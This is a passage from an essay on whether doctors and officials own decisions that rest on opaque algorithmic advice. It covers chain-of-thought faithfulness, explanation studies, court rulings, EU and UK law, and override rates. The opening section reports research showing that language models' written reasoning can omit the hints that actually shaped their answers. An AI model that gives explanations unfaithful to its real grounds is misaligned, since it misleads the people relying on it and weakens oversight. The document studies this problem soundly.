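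A model's failure to mention a helpful hint could mislead a doctor even when its advice is good. Suppose she writes in the notes that her patient probably needs the drug. A language model reads the notes, returns "treat" and gives only medical reasons, so she takes its answer as a second opinion. Agreement from an independent model could raise her confidence from 80% to 97%, as in the earlier example, but if this model just repeated the view in her notes, its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident.

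Hint tests can only detect influences that the researchers planted. A chain of thought might mention the professor's remark and still omit whatever else affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If inserting a mistake into one step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably didn't depend much on that step.

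Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) took a newer approach, using probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports that before a model had written any reasoning, the probes were as good at predicting whether it would use a hint as another language model that read the entire chain of thought. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than the other model. Much of the evidence about the real grounds was therefore present before the written reasons were, and some of it never appeared in them.

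The written reasoning may still affect the recommendation. A colleague who knows a judge well may predict her ruling before she starts to deliberate, and her deliberation can still produce the ruling. A probe detects only the influence that its makers trained it to find, so it doesn't give a doctor the grounds for a particular recommendation. But a hospital that already suspected its model of using missed appointments might learn more from a probe than from thousands of explanations.

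Suppose tests showed that a model's explanations were faithful 80% of the time. The doctor reading today's explanation would not know whether it was one of the faithful ones. As with the model's 90% success rate, she would have only a track record to rely on, though it would now cover explanations as well as recommendations. Some researchers are trying to narrow this gap. A benchmark by Shen and colleagues (2026) assesses whether individual chains of thought are faithful instead of giving each model an average. Until such methods work reliably in clinical practice, she has to take it largely on trust that a written explanation gives the real grounds for a recommendation.

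### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. Vaassen cites studies going back to 2000 in which plausible explanations made people trust decisions more, which is an improvement only if people trust good advice more than bad. Vaassen also cites studies in which explanations helped people assess how reliable or fair a system was.

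Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong, and didn't improve their results compared with seeing the answers alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see exactly how the model calculated each price were worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments than those who couldn't, possibly because they had too much to take in.

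Results were better when an explanation made the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, explanations reduced how many wrong answers people accepted, since following a marked route takes less effort than finding one. Mazes are a favourable case, however, because a route that goes through a wall is easier to notice than an error in a paragraph about a patient's prognosis, where nothing may look out of place.

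Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained all its answers, right and wrong, so their experiment can't show whether the explanations made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

To improve a doctor's decisions, an explanation has to help her tell when the model is wrong. Suppose her model is right about 90 patients in 100. A fluent system writes explanations that convince her for 86 of those 90 patients, and for eight of the ten whom the model gets wrong. When she is convinced, the model is right about 91% of the time, barely more than its overall 90%. When she isn't convinced, it is still right about four patients in six. If she overruled it for those six, she would get 88 patients right, compared with 90 if she always followed it.

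Suppose a clumsier system also convinces her of 86 of the 90 correct answers, but of only two of the ten wrong ones, because its arguments for wrong answers tend to contain visible errors. When she is convinced, the model is right 98% of the time (86 out of 88). When she isn't, it is wrong in eight cases out of 12, so she should overrule it. She then gets 94 patients right.

| | Fluent system | Clumsier system |
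|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor convinced | 86 | 86 |
| Model right, doctor not convinced | 4 | 4 |
| Model wrong, doctor convinced | 8 | 2 |
| Model wrong, doctor not convinced | 2 | 8 |

These figures depend on whether wrong recommendations come with worse arguments and whether she can tell, not on whether the explanations are faithful. As language models get better at writing, their explanations could become less useful for spotting wrong recommendations, unless their arguments for wrong answers remain easy to fault.

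### Owning reasons that the model did not use

Suppose the model that favours patients who keep their appointments recommends treating a man mainly because he has never missed one. A language model attached to it generates the explanation that his lactate is high, his blood pressure is falling, and the guidelines recommend the drug for patients like him. This explanation is false about why the model recommended treatment, but everything in it about the man may be true, and the doctor can check it. She looks at the results, reads the guidelines, examines him and decides to treat him for those reasons.

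The lactate, the blood pressure and the guideline are then her own operative grounds. It doesn't matter that the model used something else, just as a mathematician who has checked a proof doesn't need to know how its author thought of it. Unlike the doctor who follows the model and cites lactate to the family afterwards, she considered the lactate before she decided, and would not have treated the man if it had been normal. This is a serious difficulty for the strong thesis, because she has reasons that she understands, accepts and can defend, even though she hasn't learned the operative grounds of the recommendation.

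A defender of the thesis could reply that someone who finds her own reasons for a decision is no longer basing it on the model's recommendation and is using the recommendation only as a suggestion. That may be right, but it would mean that people can take advice from an opaque system and still own the decision if they find their own reasons for it. The thesis would then apply only to people who rely on the recommendation itself.

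If the doctor treats only when she can confirm the reasons, she will sometimes reject good advice because the explanation was poor, as she would with four of the fluent system's 100 patients. She also gains nothing from an explanation she cannot assess. Many people found ChatGPT's moral advice persuasive whichever side it supported. If a system can produce equally persuasive arguments for treating and not treating, she has little reason to believe either conclusion until she has looked for what the arguments leave out.

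The problem is harder when she treats several patients. Suppose two men have the same moderately high lactate and the same risk of side effects, so that a reasonable doctor could decide either way. One has kept his appointments and the other has missed several. The model recommends the drug for the first man, with an explanation that emphasizes his lactate, and recommends against it for the second, with an explanation that emphasizes the side effects. The doctor checks both explanations, finds them sound and agrees. She has a good reason for each decision, but the men's attendance determined which reason she saw, and so which of them got the drug.

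She could discover this by comparing her decisions. Peters would expect her stated reasons to constrain her. If she had written that moderately high lactate was enough for one man, she would have had to ask why it wasn't enough for the other. A hospital could check for such inconsistencies across hundreds of patients without knowing the model's operative grounds, but it would still have to find out what explained the inconsistencies.

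The man who didn't get the drug has a complaint even if nobody makes that comparison. His doctor can give him a reason that is true, relevant and her own, and he still won't learn that he would have received the drug if he had kept his appointments. If he asks why the software advised against the drug, she should say she doesn't know rather than read him the explanation on her screen as though it were the answer.

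## What courts, statutes and override records say about whose decision it is

A patient who suspects that software led his doctor to refuse him a drug might sue, but the judges would not ask whether the doctor's decision was authentic. Courts settle narrower questions, such as whether an official's letter binds the government or whether a bank must explain why it refused a loan. To answer them, courts have had to say who made a decision, if anyone did, and what a person may base a decision on. Their answers don't resolve the philosophical dispute, because a legal test exists to protect somebody or to determine who pays, and it can do that well regardless of what went on in the decider's mind.

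### A letter nobody meant to send

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano spoke to both men, typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters, and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including an estimated interest charge. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later cancelled only a small part of the interest and denied ever agreeing to cancel the rest.

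In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, because two of them held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. They reasoned that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. Celantano had sent the letter, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

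AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to an earlier case, *Semunigus*. A refugee tribunal member had signed a decision on the same day that new arguments arrived, and the court had to decide whether the decision was already final. Justice Kerr, dissenting in Pintarich's case, thought a test from that setting was little help in deciding whether a mistaken letter counts as a decision. He also suspected that the expectation of a mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

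Kerr would have asked whether the officer followed the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the file, and he had the authority and the intention to send a letter. If he had dictated it and then signed a mistyped version without checking, the office could not have disowned it by saying he meant something else. Kerr added that a court's order is still a decision when it fails to express what the judge intended. He would have excluded only acts that did not even appear to have legal effect, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

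The template was not an opaque model, but the two tests also give different results for algorithmic advice. Under the majority's test, a doctor who accepts forty alerts at the end of a night shift arguably never decides to treat anyone, because the only conclusion she reaches is to clear the next alert. She does decide under Kerr's test, because prescribing is her job and everyone who sees the order will take it to be hers. A doctor who accepts a recommendation because the model is right nine times in ten passes both tests, since neither requires her to know what the model based it on.

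The majority's test is closer to what Hieronymi means by settling a question, but it can be hard on the person affected. Because nobody had thought about Pintarich's request, the office could charge him interest he believed he no longer owed. A hospital could try the same argument to disown an order that a doctor had approved without thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because officials now depend so much on automated systems. Kerr's test is better for a family who want to hold the hospital responsible for a death, because it relies on things they can see.

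### When the score is the decision

Unlike Pintarich's case, which had a result but no decision-maker, a German case had two possible decision-makers, and each could say the other had decided. SCHUFA, a company that predicts whether people will repay their debts, sells its scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

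Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. On a narrow reading, the article might not have helped OQ, because SCHUFA had only produced an automated score, and the bank, which made the decision, could say that an employee was involved.

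In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't have the information. Since the score counts as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies.

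The court did not say that the bank's employee had failed to decide, and it didn't examine her reasoning. She might have read the application, considered how reliable SCHUFA's scores are and reached a conclusion. That would have satisfied the Australian majority, but the score would still have been a decision under Article 22. In law, one refusal can therefore involve two decisions. This is a sensible way to protect applicants, but it means the ruling is no evidence about whether the employee's decision was her own.

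Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The CJEU named no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. If doctors at a hospital gave the drug to almost every patient for whom the model returned "treat", and withheld it from almost everyone else, the same reasoning might apply to the model's output, even if each doctor had examined the patient and agreed. The hospital would then face a stricter rule, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

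### Meaningful human involvement

The test in British law now depends more directly on what the person contributed. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits most automated decisions if those affected can learn about them, contest them and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. So in most cases the test determines who is entitled to those safeguards, not whether the organisation may automate the decision.

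The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case. European data protection authorities had already tried to explain the idea in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22. They wanted human oversight to be more than a token gesture, carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

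Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found this human involvement to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

These criteria resemble the competence that Buijsman and colleagues require for autonomy and the real power over choices that Oshana requires, but they do not include evaluative access. A doctor who knows where her model tends to fail, examines the patient herself and can refuse the recommendation without being punished would probably count as meaningfully involved, even if she did not know why the model returned "treat".

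### Relying on a secret method

Two American cases concern whether a public body may rely on a score whose calculation is secret. In the first, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge their accuracy because the company behind COMPAS would not disclose how the program weighed different factors.

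The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider risk scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score must never be the determining factor. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The court noted that Loomis could at least check the answers and criminal records that went into his scores. It also accepted the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

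On this approach, a judge may consider a recommendation whose grounds are hidden as long as she has enough grounds of her own. She is then much like the doctor who reads an unfaithful explanation, checks the patient's lactate and treats him because it is high. From the warnings she learns something like the tool's track record, but not why this defendant scored as he did.

However, the sentencing judge's assurance is weak evidence, because he was estimating what he would have done without the score, and the people who read ChatGPT's moral advice were bad at such estimates.

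The court's limits are also hard to apply. It allowed judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two men commit the same crime and the judge would ordinarily imprison both. She gives one man probation because his score is low, and imprisons the other, whose score is high. She can say that she would have imprisoned the second man without the score, but he too would have received probation if his score had been low.

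The Houston teachers had more success. When deciding which teachers to dismiss, their school district relied on scores that a software company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the district didn't check the results. Even known mistakes were hard to fix. The district said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

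In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and could lose their jobs by mistake. The judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the scoring company's trade secrets protected. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify, so the court never issued a final ruling on the claim.

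Of these cases, this one comes closest to the strong thesis that ownership requires evaluative access. An employer could keep buying secret scores but could not dismiss people because of them. Yet the teachers won on their argument about checking a calculation, which is only part of evaluative access. They also argued that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for dismissal, but the judge rejected this. If SAS had published a crude formula that any teacher could work through on paper, the procedural complaint would have been much weaker, even if the formula had little to do with good teaching.

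### What the person decided about can demand

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the GDPR entitled her, or an adequate reason for withholding it. A second court had to enforce that judgment and wanted to know what the agency must tell her.

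The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the ruling that followed. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, since she probably couldn't understand it. It might be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the agency believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

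The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. An agency would not meet this requirement by having a language model write plausible reasons for each refusal, even if those reasons were true of the customer. An agency whose own model was too complex for anyone to explain would struggle to comply, and might have to use a simpler model.

This right belongs to the customer, not to the phone company employee who turned her down, who may have seen only the result of the assessment. If the agency complies, the customer could know more about the grounds for the refusal than the employee who made it.

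Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask the organisation using an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to certain "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it plainly covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help.

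A bank might answer that its model recommended refusal, that its staff follow the model unless the documents show an error, and that they found none. This would be an honest account of the grounds the bank acted on, even if the bank didn't know why the model recommended refusal. The wording of Article 86 leaves open whether the model's grounds are among the "main elements" that the bank must explain. The doctor's patient would usually have no right to such an explanation, because most software for choosing treatments is not on the list of uses that the article covers.

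### Oversight and its postponement

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

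These rules partly answer Elden's complaint that institutions assign responsibility where its preconditions are missing, since they name several of those preconditions. But they don't set a minimum time for an overseer to review each case. They also mainly require general knowledge of the system, which is closer to what Lange requires for sensible deference than to evaluative access.

The oversight duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member states gave final approval to the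 part on AI in June. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether it applies before they do.

The part of the package that concerns the GDPR has not passed, and Article 22 remained unamended in early December 2026. The Commission had proposed to rewrite the article, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new version would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped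 this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### How often officials depart from a score

Records from two countries suggest that officials seldom use their power to override a system. Spanish police use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the incident, the man and the woman, and the program assigns one of five levels of risk, which affects how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. The Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reported that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases.

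The Polish figure is more extreme. From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a 24-question computerised interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change a profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks often had little time to consider the details, and some feared trouble with their superiors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, mainly because the government had set important rules by regulation instead of by statute. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

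Override records come from real offices, where decisions have consequences that are missing from laboratory studies of reliance. But an override rate alone can't establish that the programs made the decisions and the officials merely signed them.

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that people have stopped judging cases for themselves, because they may simply agree with the program. If a careful officer working alone would have chosen the same risk level as VioGén for 95 women in 100, independent judgment would also produce a 95% acceptance rate. Nor does the rate show whether people who defer to the program have thought about it. A doctor who considers every disagreement with her model, and concludes each time that the model is more reliable, will override it as rarely as one who accepts its advice without reading it.

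Officials may also influence a score before it appears. The Spanish officer has to judge, for example, how serious the violence was, and the program works from her answers, so when she accepts the result she is partly accepting her own judgment. A Polish clerk who expected a bad profile could have recorded an ambiguous answer more generously, and the figures would not have shown an override. Spanish officers also can't lower a level, so the 95% must include any cases in which they thought it was too high.

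An average override rate can also mislead. According to JD Supra, the German court in the SCHUFA case knew that lenders had refused some people with good scores, while a poor score almost always led to refusal. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank refuses 90 of the 900 with good scores and 99 of the 100 with poor ones. It has departed from the score in 91 cases, or 9%, which makes it look more independent than the Spanish police. But an applicant with a poor score has only a 1% chance of a loan, so for these applicants the score almost entirely determines the outcome.

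Frequent overrides do not guarantee good judgment. In Kentucky, judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and a 2011 law recommended release without a cash payment for people at low or moderate risk. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. The judges were certainly making decisions, but whether those decisions fitted their own values depends on whether they meant to treat the two groups differently.

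Looking at which scores people override is more informative. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two officials each override it 50 times.

| | Attentive official | Inattentive official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 40 | 3 |
| Correct scores overridden | 10 | 47 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 94 |

An attentive official and an inattentive one both override 5% of the scores. The attentive official reduces errors from 50 to 20, while the inattentive one, whose overrides are more or less random, nearly doubles them. The difference is obvious once somebody knows which scores were wrong, but often nobody does. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

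An organisation can plant errors to help tell whether a person agrees with an algorithm or merely defers to it. A hospital could add invented patients to a doctor's training session, give some of them recommendations that any doctor should reject, and see how many she catches. Having her record her own view before she sees each recommendation would also help. If she catches the planted errors, she is paying attention and is competent to overrule the model. The test won't show whether she shares the priorities built into the model, because a recommendation may rest on someone else's weighting of benefits and harms and still contain no error.

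The organisation also needs to consider how much work an override takes. If a doctor has to write a page of justification when she overrides the model but nothing when she follows it, she will override it less often, whatever she thinks of its advice. The hospital could ask for a one-sentence explanation in both cases, then compare the override rates again.
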